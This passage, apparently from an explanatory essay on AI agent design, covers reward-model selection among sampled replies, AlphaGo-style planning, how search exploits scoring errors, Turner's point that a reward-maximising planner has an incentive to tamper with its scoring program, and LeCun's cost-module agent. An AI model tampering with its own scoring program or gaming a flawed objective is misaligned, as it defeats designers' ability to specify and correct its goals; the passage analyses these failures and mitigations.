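This gives the developer some of the control that the planning robot's owner had. Replacing the reward model changes the next answer without any training. Selection can't produce a reply that the language model would never write, which limits both the benefit and the damage. But writing 16 replies takes about 16 times as much computation as writing one, and the reward model's mistakes affect users directly. Gao and colleagues' experiments showed that choosing from more replies isn't always better.

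A planner goes further by predicting what its actions would lead to. AlphaGo simulates many continuations of a game before each move. At each step of a simulation, it picks the move a that maximises

Q(s, a) + u(s, a)

where s is the position, Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached after that move, and u is a bonus that encourages it to explore. A language-model agent could similarly predict the results of several series of tool calls and score them with a learned reward. It might then notice that the quick route leads past a flooded gate before sending the robot there. It could also respond to a change in its goal without retraining.

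Searching for high-scoring plans is dangerous because it finds errors in the score as effectively as it finds good plans. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful but mistakenly scores higher than every good plan. A planner that compares 100 random plans has a 1% chance of finding and choosing such a plan, and one that compares 10,000 has a 63% chance. An error in the planner's predictions can do the same damage as an error in its reward.

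Turner's argument gives no reassurance about such agents. He describes AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans to obtain as much reward as possible, as explicitly a reward maximiser. A planner that tries to maximise the future output of its scoring program has an incentive to tamper with that program. Designers can remove this incentive by having the planner judge predicted outcomes with its current scoring program. Tampering then gains nothing unless the current program scores the resulting outcome highly.

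Yann LeCun proposed an agent with a built-in score in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Its world model predicts the results of a series of actions, and its cost module gives each predicted state a number, which is higher for worse states. The actor searches for the actions with the lowest total cost, carries out the first and then plans again. The cost module combines an intrinsic cost, which designers fix and the agent can't change by learning, with a trainable critic, which estimates future intrinsic cost beyond the point where the world model can predict in detail.

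This would give designers a place to put a written objective, which language models lack. They could add a penalty for entering the school crossing, and the agent would take it into account the next time it planned. They could also keep safety rules separate from whatever task a user sets. The 2022 paper proposes this system but doesn't report a working version of the whole thing.

It also brings back the problem seen in the boat race. Someone has to write the intrinsic cost, and the agent will search for plans that satisfy the formula while neglecting whatever it leaves out. The critic is a learned proxy, with the same weaknesses as a reward model. For a cost such as "the clinic runs out of medicine", the agent also needs a network that can recognise this in a predicted state. Designers could edit the weight on that cost at any time, but they would have to retrain the network to correct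 how it detects that a clinic has run out.
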